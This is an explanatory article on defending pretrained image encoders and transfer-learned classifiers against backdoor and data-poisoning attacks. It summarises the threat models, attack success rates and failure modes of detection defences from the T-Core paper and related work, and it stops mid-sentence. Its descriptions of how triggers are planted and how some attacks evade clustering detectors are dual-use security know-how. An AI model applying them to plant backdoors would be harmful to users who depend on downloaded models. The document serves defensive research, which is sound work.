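# Removing Backdoors from Pretrained Models on a Small Compute Budget

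## Pretrained models, backdoors and the limits of a small budget

Transfer learning adapts a machine-learning model that someone else has trained on a large dataset to a new task, using a much smaller dataset. It avoids most of the computation needed to train a model from scratch, and many people and companies could not build an accurate model any other way. However, the user did not train the downloaded model and may not have collected the data for the new task, and someone may have tampered with either.

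A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by an attacker, that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves as usual. For example, the trigger for a traffic-sign classifier might be a green sticky note, and the classifier would label any sign with the note on it as a speed limit (Yao, 2020, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*).

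Most published methods for removing backdoors assume the defender can train the whole model, often from scratch. Someone who downloaded a model because training one costs too much can rarely do that. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Secure Transfer Learning*. Their defence, T-Core (Trusted Core Bootstrapping), looks for trustworthy samples and neurons and retrains from those.

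### The encoder and the head

Suppose a user wants to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 labelled training images for this task, 5,000 per class. The user downloads an encoder, the large pretrained part of the classifier, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The user then adds a head, a few further layers that turn the features into a probability for each class. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the encoder is a ResNet18, a convolutional network of modest size, and the head has three layers. One of their encoders was trained on the 100,000 unlabelled photographs in another dataset, STL-10. That encoder with a CIFAR-10 head is the running example here.

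An encoder can learn without labels through contrastive learning. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe a popular version of it, SimCLR. The training program takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, blurring and similar operations. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair; two copies of different images form a negative pair. The encoder computes features for every copy, and a small auxiliary network turns the features of copy $i$ into a vector $z_i$. For each positive pair $(i,j)$, training then lowers the loss

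$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

in which sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ copies in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss falls as the two copies of one image move together and copies of different images move apart. Pictures of similar things tend to end up with similar features, although nobody has told the program what any picture shows.

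Labels enter only when the user trains the head. Write $g(x;\theta)$ for the encoder with its weights $\theta$, and $f(\cdot\,;\phi)$ for the head with its weights $\phi$. The whole classifier is then $h(x) = f(g(x;\theta);\phi)$, and its answer $F(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Head-only training searches for the $\phi$ that makes

$$\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

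as small as possible while $\theta$ stays fixed. Here $D$ is the downstream dataset, the user's labelled images, and $\ell$ measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the correct label.

This is common practice. Yao describes transfer learning for a model of $N$ layers as copying all but the last layer, adding a new last layer, freezing the first $K$ layers and training the rest. Google's and Facebook's tutorials at the time suggested $K = N-1$, which trains only the new layer.

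Freezing so much of the model is partly a way to save memory. To adjust a weight, the training program needs its gradient, which measures how the loss changes as the weight changes. Computing gradients throughout a deep network requires storing the layers' intermediate outputs until the calculation has run backwards through them, plus a gradient and usually some other values for every weight. A frozen encoder requires none of this storage. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and produces 512 features, while a three-layer head with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units would have about 400,000 weights. Many ordinary graphics cards could train all 11 million, but the experiments impose the limit as a rule to represent users whose encoders are much larger or whose devices are much weaker.

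### What counts as a working backdoor

Two measurements define success for the attacker and, turned round, for the defender. Let $\mathcal{P}$ stand for clean images with their correct labels, $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class, the answer that the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

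$$\text{clean accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{1}[F(x)=y],$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}\,\mid\, y\neq t}\;\mathbb{1}[F(T(x))=t].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. It excludes images from the target class because a classifier without a backdoor should also assign them to that class.

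The attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high. A user would notice a backdoor that ruined the classifier at the first routine test, but would find nothing wrong when checking a well-made one on ordinary images. In the running example, with a clean STL-10 encoder and a simple patch attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, Zhang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 85.04% and an attack success rate of 92.21%. The defender wants to lower the attack success rate while keeping the accuracy. Either is easy alone; an untrained head, for example, has no backdoor but is also inaccurate.

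Even a classifier with no backdoor has an attack success rate above zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target class. If a ten-class classifier is 85% accurate and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, it will assign about 1.7% of the images from other classes to the target class. At 60% accuracy, the figure is 4.4%. An attack success rate of 4% could therefore come from ordinary errors in the less accurate classifier, but in the more accurate one it may indicate a weak backdoor.

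### Where the backdoor gets in

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three threats according to which part the attacker reaches.

In encoder poisoning, the backdoor is in the pretrained encoder and the user's own data are clean. Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers, a dishonest provider who trains the encoder and a third party who alters someone else's clean encoder and republishes it. Zhang and colleagues add a supplier who slips poisoned images into an honest provider's pretraining data. These attackers differ considerably in power. *SSL-Cleanse* (2023), a paper on detecting and removing such backdoors, treats control over the training process, including the loss function, as the stronger assumption, and an attacker who only contributes images lacks that control.

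It may seem odd that a backdoor can aim at the class "bird" in an encoder that has no classes. The attack works through the features. The attacker arranges for triggered images to receive nearly the same features as genuine images of the target class, so that for a triggered image $T(x)$ and a genuine bird $b$,

$$g(T(x)) \approx g(b), \quad\text{and hence usually}\quad f(g(T(x))) \approx f(g(b)).$$

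The user then trains a head on clean photographs. The head correctly learns that features of this sort mean "bird", and the backdoor then works. The user's data don't reveal it because they contain no trigger. Jia and colleagues attacked an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and built a classifier for German traffic signs on top of it; the attack success rate was 99%. In most of their tests, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also inserted backdoors into two encoders that had been in real use, OpenAI's CLIP and one from Google, with high attack success rates on both.

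Yao had already shown something similar for encoders trained with labels. An ordinary backdoor ties its trigger to an output label, so transfer learning removes the backdoor when it discards the output layer. His "latent" backdoor ties the trigger to the output of an intermediate layer, and survives as long as the user keeps the layers up to that one frozen. Of the four defences he tried, only training more of the layers disrupted it. That may reduce accuracy, and a small budget rules it out.

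Encoder poisoning also works outside image classification. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* demonstrates it for encoders of program code, and points out that defences that search the user's data for poison will find none. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2025) transfers backdoors from pretrained vision models to object detection and image segmentation. T-Core covers only image classification.

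In dataset poisoning (Threat-2), the encoder is clean, but the attacker has put a limited number of triggered images into the downstream dataset, perhaps because the user collected images from the open internet or bought them from a careless supplier. Zhang and colleagues assume that this attacker knows neither the encoder's weights nor its architecture. The backdoor forms during head-only training, when the head learns to associate the features the encoder extracts from the trigger with the target class.

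An attacker who supplies both the encoder and the data can use the same trigger in both. Zhang and colleagues call this adaptive poisoning (Threat-3), but the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, so same-trigger poisoning is a plainer name. Cleaning only the encoder or only the data may then leave a working backdoor. Sharing a trigger also strengthens weak attacks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate of SSLBackdoor, an encoder attack, rose from 36% alone to 87% when the training images carried the same trigger. For CorruptEncoder, another encoder attack, the rate rose from 58% to 92%.

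Two attackers may also act independently, one through the encoder and one through the dataset, with different triggers and target classes. A defence could then remove one backdoor and miss the other, so Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate for each trigger. They describe the encoder attack as consistently more potent, but their figures contain exceptions. With CorruptEncoder in the encoder and a simple patch attack in the data, the encoder's trigger worked on 35% of images and the dataset's trigger on 83%.

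In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. None involves a poisoned pretrained encoder. The concern about encoders is based instead on opportunity, since anyone can upload or download a model on platforms such as Hugging Face.

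### How much poison is 20%?

Papers on poisoning quote percentages, and an attack can look heavy or light depending on what the percentage is a percentage of. In most of the dataset-poisoning tests on CIFAR-10 the target class is "bird", with 5,000 clean images. The attacker takes 1,250 images of other things, adds the trigger and labels them as birds. The class now holds 6,250 images, and its poison rate is

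$$\frac{1{,}250}{5{,}000 + 1{,}250} = 20\%.$$

The attacker relabelled existing images, so the dataset still holds 50,000 images and its overall poison rate is 1,250 / 50,000, or 2.5%. If the attacker had added new images instead, the rate would be 2.4%.

The count is slightly different for an attack that doesn't change labels. SIG, one of the seven dataset attacks, marks images already in the target class, so the class does not grow. Marking 20% of the class means marking 1,000 images, or 2% of the dataset.

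The share of the whole training set that a given poisoning rate in the target class represents also depends on the dataset. A patch attack that poisons 20% of the target class uses 562 poisoned images in GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, or 1.4% of its 39,209 training images. The same attack uses 2,646 of the 73,257 training images (3.6%) in SVHN, a set of house-number digits, and 125 of the 5,000 labelled training images (2.5%) in STL-10.

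One in forty CIFAR-10 images is poisoned, but a defence that sorts one class at a time faces a rate of one in five in the bird class. Ten images drawn at random from that class have about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of all being clean, and for fifty images the chance is roughly one in 70,000. However, clean images still outnumber poisoned ones four to one within the class, and T-Core's selection of trusted samples depends on a clean majority.

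Poisoning an encoder through its pretraining data can take far less. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which introduced SSLBackdoor, reports that the attack stops working when fewer than 0.05% of the images carry the trigger. In a pretraining set of 100,000 images, that is fifty.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender in the T-Core paper is the user, or a security firm that works on the user's own machine because the user prefers not to send personal data elsewhere. The defender may inspect or change anything in the encoder and the downstream dataset. The restrictions are as follows.

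The defender has neither the pretraining images, which model providers tend to keep private, nor a separate set of downstream images known to be free of poison. This is a stricter condition than in much of the literature, which assumes that such a set is available. Two of the detection methods that Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison needed 1,000 clean samples to run. A person checking a few hundred bird photographs could throw out any with a strange square in the corner, but would still miss some poisoned images, because several of the attacks use triggers that are hard or impossible to see, and one leaves every label correct. Taking new photographs with a trusted camera would be safer, where the task allows it.

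The defender also does not know whether the encoder, the dataset, both or neither contains a backdoor, so a defence has to work even when no one knows which part to clean. It must not damage a clean encoder or clean data, since most users presumably have both.

The defence has too little memory to compute gradients for the whole network, but it can run for a relatively long time, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a user will wait for a safe classifier. It can therefore make many passes over the data, as long as each one uses little memory. T-Core does this by training the head repeatedly and updating only small parts of the encoder.

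None of the attackers knows how the user will train or what defence the user will run. This assumption favours the defender, and it does not hold for an attacker who has read the T-Core paper.

The defender must deliver a classifier that is itself safe, so Zhang and colleagues leave out of the main comparison methods that screen each input at the time of use and reject suspicious ones. Screening leaves the backdoor in place and can increase the computation needed to run the classifier by up to two orders of magnitude, which is a problem for users with weak devices.

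### The twelve attacks used as test cases

Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core and competing methods against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets. Some of the dataset attacks include cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger, or something like it, but keep their true labels. This makes the link between the trigger and the target class less simple and harder to detect. In these tests, the cover rate was a quarter of the poison rate.

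The table's last column gives the attack success rate under head-only training with no defence. For the encoder attacks, it gives the range across all the downstream tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried with clean data. For the dataset attacks, it gives the range across two datasets, GTSRB and the ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | What it alters | Labels changed? | Assumption it strains | Success with no defence |
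|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Weights of a clean encoder | No labels involved | Clean downstream data give a clean classifier | 98–100% |
| DRUPE | Weights of a clean encoder | No labels involved | Triggered images stand apart in feature space | 80–98% |
| SSLBackdoor | Unlabelled pretraining images of one category (visible patch) | No labels involved | An honest provider's encoder is clean | 36% |
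| CTRL | A tiny share of the unlabelled pretraining images | No labels involved | Triggered images stand apart in feature space | 7–45% |
| CorruptEncoder | Unlabelled pretraining images | No labels involved | Poisoning an encoder takes control of its training | 58% |
| BadNets | Downstream images (small fixed patch) | Yes | Very little under full training; it is the baseline | 93–95% |
| Blended | Downstream images (pattern mixed into the picture) | Yes | The trigger is small and in one place | 40–90% |
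| SIG | Downstream images already in the target class | No | Poisoned samples have wrong labels | 55–74% |
| WaNet | Downstream images (slight warping) | Yes, except cover samples | The trigger is one fixed pattern | 3–9% |
| TaCT | Downstream images of chosen source classes | Yes, except cover samples | The trigger works on every class | 89–95% |
| Adap-Blend | Downstream images (blended trigger that varies) | Yes, except cover samples | Poisoned samples cluster in feature space | 24–70% |
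| Adap-Patch | Downstream images (patches that vary) | Yes, except cover samples | Poisoned samples cluster in feature space | 6–28% |

The encoder attacks differ most in how easily their triggered images can be told apart from clean ones by their features. *DSBA* (2026) plots the features of both and finds that BadEncoder's triggered images lie well away from the clean ones. CTRL's are so mixed up with ordinary altered copies of clean images that a classifier trained to separate the two failed. DRUPE is designed to remove the gap between clean and triggered images and to spread the triggered images more widely. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests DRUPE against detectors that examine a finished classifier. On infected traffic-sign classifiers, an existing detector reached an accuracy of 4%, and the paper's improved version reached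 60%. The test used only five backdoored models, so the figures are rough, but a detector with 60% accuracy would still miss many infected models.

CTRL, SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder work through pretraining images alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduced CTRL, attributes the weakness to the goal of contrastive learning itself. The loss rewards an encoder for giving altered copies of an image the same features, so a trigger that survives the alterations becomes part of what those copies share. This indirect route limits the attack's reach. Zhang and colleagues note that CTRL works only when the downstream classes also occur in the pretraining data, so they tested it with the same dataset for pretraining and the downstream task. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier encoder attacks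 on similar grounds.

BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the standard examples of dataset attacks. NIST observes that attacks that leave labels unchanged, such as SIG, usually need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker, who often controls the images but not the labels. It also notes that most defences were designed for fixed triggers, a limitation that WaNet exploits.

The attack success rate for TaCT has to be measured on the source class. On CIFAR-10, the trigger makes the model classify trucks as birds, while dogs, frogs and horses with the same trigger keep their correct labels in the training data. Averaging over all nine non-target classes would make the backdoor look weak even if it worked perfectly on trucks. Partial backdoors like this one also take more searching to find. Yao adapted his trigger-reconstruction method to them by checking every pair of source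 and target classes instead of every target class, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a dataset with 43 traffic sign classes.

"Adap" in the last two names refers to older defences that look for clusters of poisoned samples in feature space, not to T-Core.

The last column of the table matters for interpreting any result that uses these attacks. Zhang and colleagues summarise T-Core's results by saying that attack success rates stay below 10% for each of the three threats. But without any defence, WaNet is already below 10% on both datasets in the table, Adap-Patch on the ImageNet subset, and CTRL on two of its three datasets, so a rate below 10% in those cases is little evidence that a defence works. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of WaNet, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to their trigger patterns, which vary from sample to sample. A frozen encoder may be another reason,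 since a head can only learn from the encoder's output, and an encoder trained to ignore small distortions may preserve little of a slight warp. BadNets, TaCT, BadEncoder and DRUPE are the harder tests, with success rates of at least 80% in every undefended case in the table.

All twelve attacks had appeared by 2024, and newer ones exist. *DSBA* describes a March 2026 attack that trains the encoder to match the distribution of triggered features to that of clean ones, taking DRUPE's approach further. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that backdoors planted during contrastive pretraining need their own defences. A user who cannot tell whether the encoder or the dataset is at fault needs a defence that also works against a plain patch in the training images.

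## Why defences made for full training fail when only the head is trained

A plain patch in the training images is one of the easier cases for older defences when the defender trains the whole network. Zhang and colleagues tested nine published defences with the encoder frozen to see how well they work when the defender can't do that. Six look for poisoned samples in the training data, two try to stop a backdoor from forming during training, and one removes suspicious parts of a finished model. Each relies on an assumption about how poison differs from everything else.

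The tests use four of the twelve attacks: BadNets and Blended, which poison the dataset, and BadEncoder and DRUPE, which involve the encoder. When the downstream dataset is poisoned, the poison rate is 20% of the target class.

### Detecting poisoned samples

A detection method decides which training samples to discard, and the user trains on the rest. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it discards, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it discards. Most such methods follow a routine that *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls post-hoc. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data in the ordinary way, lets the backdoor form, and examines the classifier for signs of which samples caused it.

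Three of the six methods look for those signs in the features. Take every training image labelled "bird" and record the output of the last hidden layer, just before the classifier's final layer. If the network recognises real birds by their wings and beaks but poisoned trucks by a patch, the images should fall into two groups. Activation Clustering divides the class into two clusters and treats one of them, usually the smaller, as suspect. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the features of the class vary most, and gives image $i$, with features $z_i$, the score

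$$s_i = \big((z_i-\bar z)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average for the class. When a poisoned group lies well away from the clean one, the line between the two groups is a direction of large variation, so the poisoned images get high scores and the method discards them. SPECTRE refines this by first estimating the normal spread of the features with statistics that tolerate outliers. It then rescales the features, so that ordinary variety among birds does not hide the poison.

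STRIP instead examines the classifier's predictions. It overlays other pictures on an image and measures the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A picture of a bird with a ship overlaid on it usually gets an uncertain prediction, which has high entropy. But an image with a strong trigger is still classified as the target class whatever is overlaid on it, so its entropy stays low.

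The two newest methods don't wait for such differences to appear. Confusion training (CT), which Qi and colleagues introduced, adds a second, harmless poisoning to the first. The defender takes a small set of images known to be clean, gives them random labels $Y^*$, and trains on them together with the suspect data. For a suspect batch $(X,Y)$ and a clean batch $X'$, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(h(X),Y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(h(X'),Y^*\big),$$

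with $\lambda$ small enough for the random labels to dominate. They destroy the link between what a picture shows and its label. The clean images contain no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target class survives. Any sample whose label the confused classifier still predicts correctly is therefore suspect. On CIFAR-10 the method needs between 250 and 2,000 clean images.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a clean set, but without labels. It trains a separate detector network by alternating two opposite steps. The first lowers a loss on the clean set, such as the variance of the network's raw class scores, and the second raises a loss on the suspect data. The two steps roughly cancel for clean images, but only the second acts on poisoned images, so these end up with a high loss. When poison is rare, clean images dominate the second step, so an inner loop first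 picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, and the second step raises the loss only on those.

Zhang and colleagues tested all six methods on the running example, a clean STL-10 encoder with a CIFAR-10 head. They gave CT and ASSET 1,000 clean images. After each method discarded the images it flagged, they trained a new head on the rest. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | BadNets: poison found | Clean images discarded | Attack success afterwards | Blended: poison found | Clean images discarded | Attack success afterwards |
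|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 92.21 | – | – | 89.12 |
| STRIP | 6.08 | 6.18 | 87.16 | 6.00 | 5.15 | 83.01 |
| Activation Clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 76.02 | 0.00 | 6.86 | 82.48 |
| Spectral Signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 59.24 | 64.48 | 36.81 | 39.21 |
| SPECTRE | 22.16 | 37.89 | 74.80 | 29.44 | 37.71 | 68.60 |
| CT | 0.00 | – | 92.21 | 0.00 | – | 89.12 |
| ASSET | 32.16 | 1.23 | 64.68 | 22.88 | 1.46 | 87.10 |

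STRIP discarded 6% of the poisoned images and 5% to 6% of the clean ones, which is about as good as picking images at random. CT found none of the 1,250 poisoned images, and the classifier's accuracy and attack success rate stayed the same to the last digit, so CT presumably discarded nothing. Activation Clustering found 72% of the BadNets poisoned images, but the roughly 350 it missed still produced an attack success rate of 76%.

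The large losses of clean images under Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE result more from a setting than from the features. Both methods discard a fixed number of images based on an assumed amount of poison. The percentages in the table imply about 18,750 discarded images in every case, which is 1.5 times 1,250 for each of the ten classes. If the quota was the same in every class, each method discarded 1,875 of the 6,250 images labelled "bird", and choosing them at random would have caught 30% of the poison. Spectral Signatures caught more than that on both attacks, while SPECTRE, its refinement, caught less on both.

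### Why a frozen encoder blurs the two groups

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the feature-based methods by where the features come from. In full training the network can develop a strong response of its own to the trigger, which pushes the poisoned images into a separate group. In dataset poisoning the encoder is clean and frozen, so it has no such response. The last hidden layer can only rework what the encoder provides. If the head's hidden layers stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, and $u(x)$ is their output, then

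$$\|u(x)-u(x')\| \le L\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|.$$

Images that the encoder places close together stay close unless the head stretches the space a great deal.

The encoder keeps some information about the trigger. Otherwise the head could not tell a truck with a patch from one without, and the attack would not succeed 92% of the time. The patch changes a truck's features enough to move it across the boundary into "bird", but this kind of detection needs a much larger change, one that would make the moved trucks an obvious cluster among the birds.

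As evidence, Zhang and colleagues plot the features with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. The poisoned images form a group with a clear boundary after the whole network is fine-tuned, but the boundary blurs or disappears when only the head is trained. Pan and colleagues found a similar overlap in their own plots but attributed it to pretraining. In their account, the network starts out with useful knowledge, so poisoned and clean images separate less than in a network trained from scratch. The two explanations differ on whether fine-tuning every layer would help. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the detection rates are better evidence than the plots.

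Confusion training (CT) fails for a related reason. The random labels are meant to stop the classifier from fitting clean images, but a frozen encoder still supplies features that separate birds from trucks, so the head can relearn the true labels from the suspect data. Zhang and colleagues applied CT to the head alone and looked at the 40% of training images with the lowest loss. Many of these images were clean and could not be distinguished from the poisoned ones.

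Pan and colleagues had already run the same six methods with only the last layer trained, so their results provide a rough independent check. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on about 4,500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the percentage of Blended poison that each method found in their two tests and in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The poison rates differ between tests and are given as shares of the whole dataset.

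| Method | Pan: whole network, from scratch (5% poison) | Pan: last layer only (20% poison) | Zhang: three-layer head only (2.5% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 17.3 | 67.1 | 6.0 |
| Activation Clustering | 65.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Spectral Signatures | 99.8 | 11.6 | 64.5 |
| SPECTRE | 99.8 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| CT | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ASSET | 100 | 99.2 | 22.9 |

In both groups' tests, Activation Clustering and CT worked to some extent in full training but found almost nothing with a frozen encoder. However, in the test by Pan and colleagues, CT still found 82% of the poison from another attack, which leaves labels unchanged, when only the last layer was trained. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE rank in opposite order in the two groups' tests. The heavy poisoning in the middle column may partly explain this, because at 20% of the dataset the poisoned images outnumber the real members of the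 target class by roughly two to one. STRIP was weak even in full training, so the frozen encoder can't be the cause of its weakness.

The largest disagreement is over ASSET, which found 99.2% of the poison when tested by its inventors, Pan and colleagues, but 22.9% when tested by Zhang and colleagues. The detector network is a likelier cause of the gap than the poison rate, since in full training ASSET left no more than 17 poisoned images at any rate from 0.05% to 50%. Pan and colleagues train the detector in full. Zhang and colleagues object that this means training an additional full network, and they attribute ASSET's poor result to how few weights it could adjust. If they are right, their result reflects what ASSET achieves on a small budget and doesn't show that the poison has become impossible to find.

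The limit may also be less strict for detection than for the classifier. Qi and colleagues point out that a defender can clean a dataset with a light network such as a ResNet18 and then train a much larger model of a different design on the result. A user with a huge encoder could, in principle, train a small separate network on the downstream images to find the poison. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It would require enough downstream images to train the small network, plus a clean set for CT or ASSET. It also would not repair a poisoned encoder.

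### Suppressing the backdoor during training

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and trained a network from scratch. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The network learns the trigger quickly because it is a shortcut that always leads to the same label, while learning to recognise an animal in different poses and lighting takes many epochs.

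ABL exploits this in two stages. With $D$ the whole training set, the first stage minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\mathrm{sign}\big(\ell(h(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

While an image's loss is above $\gamma$, this is ordinary training. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training pushes it up again. Clean images stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones are supposed to fall below it because their loss drops so quickly. The defender then isolates the images with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the dataset. The second stage trains normally on the rest and raises the loss on the isolated set to unlearn the link between trigger and label. The isolated set does not have to contain all the poison, as Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% was enough even when half the dataset was poisoned.

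The causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD) also uses this difference. It trains a first model for only a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor and little else. It then trains a second model on the same data while minimising the mutual information between the two models' features, a measure of how much one set reveals about the other. The second model should then learn everything except the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did not test several other suppression methods, because those methods either train the entire encoder or monitor activation functions that head-only training leaves unchanged.

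The ABL and CBD experiments used an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a head for GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. The table shows ABL's results at different isolation rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy, attack success rate (both in per cent) and how many of the isolated images were poisoned. BadNets and Blended are dataset-poisoning cases, with 562 poisoned images in the dataset. BadEncoder and DRUPE are same-trigger cases, with about 525.

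| Images isolated | BadNets | Blended | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5 / 91.1 / – | 77.6 / 83.1 / – | 78.1 / 99.97 / – | 74.4 / 98.6 / – |
| 392 (1%) | 46.7 / 64.9 / 0 | 46.6 / 49.8 / 0 | 44.7 / 98.3 / 0 | 20.4 / 96.2 / 1 |
| 1,960 (5%) | 38.3 / 61.8 / 0 | 39.0 / 57.7 / 0 | 42.1 / 98.0 / 401 | 17.2 / 1.3 / 458 |
| 3,920 (10%) | 27.9 / 72.5 / 36 | 25.7 / 66.5 / 0 | 30.1 / 95.9 / 519 | 13.5 / 0.4 / 464 |
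| 5,881 (15%) | 17.5 / 83.7 / 147 | 16.5 / 30.4 / 0 | 17.5 / 0.0 / 520 | 11.0 / 0.4 / 480 |
| 7,841 (20%) | 14.3 / 68.1 / 146 | 10.4 / 38.7 / 122 | 13.6 / 0.03 / 520 | 7.1 / 0.02 / 482 |

At the 1% setting with BadNets, ABL isolated 392 images, none of them poisoned. A random choice of 392 images would have included five or six poisoned ones. At 5%, a random choice would have included 28, and ABL again found none. So the poisoned images were among the slower ones to learn. Unlearning 392 clean images also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31 points.

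The results at higher isolation rates are less informative, because ABL assumes that the isolated set is much smaller than the poisoned set. Li and colleagues give the example of isolating 1% when 10% is poisoned. Here, only 1.4% of the dataset is poisoned, so a 5% isolation rate makes ABL unlearn at least 1,398 clean images, even if it ranks every image perfectly. Some of the loss in accuracy would therefore have happened whether or not the model learned the backdoor first.

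In the same-trigger cases, the assumption partly holds. With BadEncoder, 401 of the 525 poisoned images were among the fastest-learned 5%, although none was in the fastest 1%. Unlearning those 401 still left the attack success rate at 98%, perhaps because the encoder itself carries the backdoor and the head learns the same link from clean images. The rate dropped to zero only when accuracy had fallen to 17.5%.

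CBD did somewhat better on accuracy but no better overall. The longer its first model trains, the more its second model is trained to avoid. The table cells show clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

| Epochs for the first model | BadNets | Blended | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.2 / 96.4 | 77.1 / 92.1 | 79.4 / 99.7 | 74.7 / 99.3 |
| 1 | 75.1 / 93.8 | 74.6 / 89.8 | 75.8 / 99.5 | 45.6 / 97.0 |
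| 7 | 63.2 / 78.6 | 57.5 / 88.6 | 54.0 / 0.2 | 39.5 / 93.3 |
| 9 | 61.5 / 77.5 | 51.9 / 54.9 | 53.4 / 0.8 | 38.8 / 92.8 |

CBD removed the backdoor only for BadEncoder, and accuracy fell by 25 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first model had learned clean and backdoor features together, so avoiding its features harmed both. The undefended rows also show roughly how noisy these experiments are. For Blended on traffic signs, the attack success rate without a defence is 83% in the ABL table and 92% in the CBD table, so a difference of a few points between two cells means little.

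The loss curves suggest why these defences fail. When a model is trained from scratch, it learns poisoned images first, as Li and colleagues found. When only the head is trained, the loss falls faster for both poisoned and clean images, and the order changes. With BadNets, the two losses fall at about the same pace, and with Blended, the model learns the clean images first. In the same-trigger cases, the poisoned images are ahead, but only for the first few epochs.

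This makes sense because clean images were slow to learn when the network also had to learn how to recognise things, and a pretrained encoder can already do most of that. The trigger is new to a clean encoder, which may represent it only faintly. An encoder that carries the same backdoor already represents the trigger strongly, so poisoned images partly regain their head start. The amount of poison may also matter, since Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images drops faster at higher poison rates, and their tests had about seven times as much poison as the traffic-sign tests. They also call the choice of $\gamma$ the core of the method. Zhang and colleagues varied the isolation rate but report no results for other values of $\gamma$, so a version of ABL tuned for head-only training might do better. It would still have to handle Blended images that are learned later than clean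 ones.

### Removing suspicious channels without data

Removal methods work on a finished classifier, so they could in principle deal with all three threats. Most need clean images, either to retrain the model or to reconstruct the trigger, but Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) needs no data. It uses the model's weights to identify suspicious channels and deletes them. A channel is a group of neurons in one layer that share weights and compute one feature.

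The idea starts from a quantity that the defender would like to know. Let $a_k^{(l)}(x)$ be the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ for the image $x$. Its trigger-activated change is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(x) = \big\|a_k^{(l)}(x) - a_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\|_2,$$

the amount by which the trigger alters the channel's output. Channels that carry the backdoor should have large values, but nobody can compute them without the trigger. CLP uses a substitute, $\sigma_k^{(l)}$, the spectral norm of the channel's weights, which is the largest factor by which those weights can magnify a difference between two inputs. For any inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ to the channel, the difference between its outputs is at most $\sigma_k^{(l)}\|z_1-z_2\|$. A channel with a large $\sigma_k^{(l)}$ has room to react strongly to a trigger.

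CLP deletes channel $k$ if

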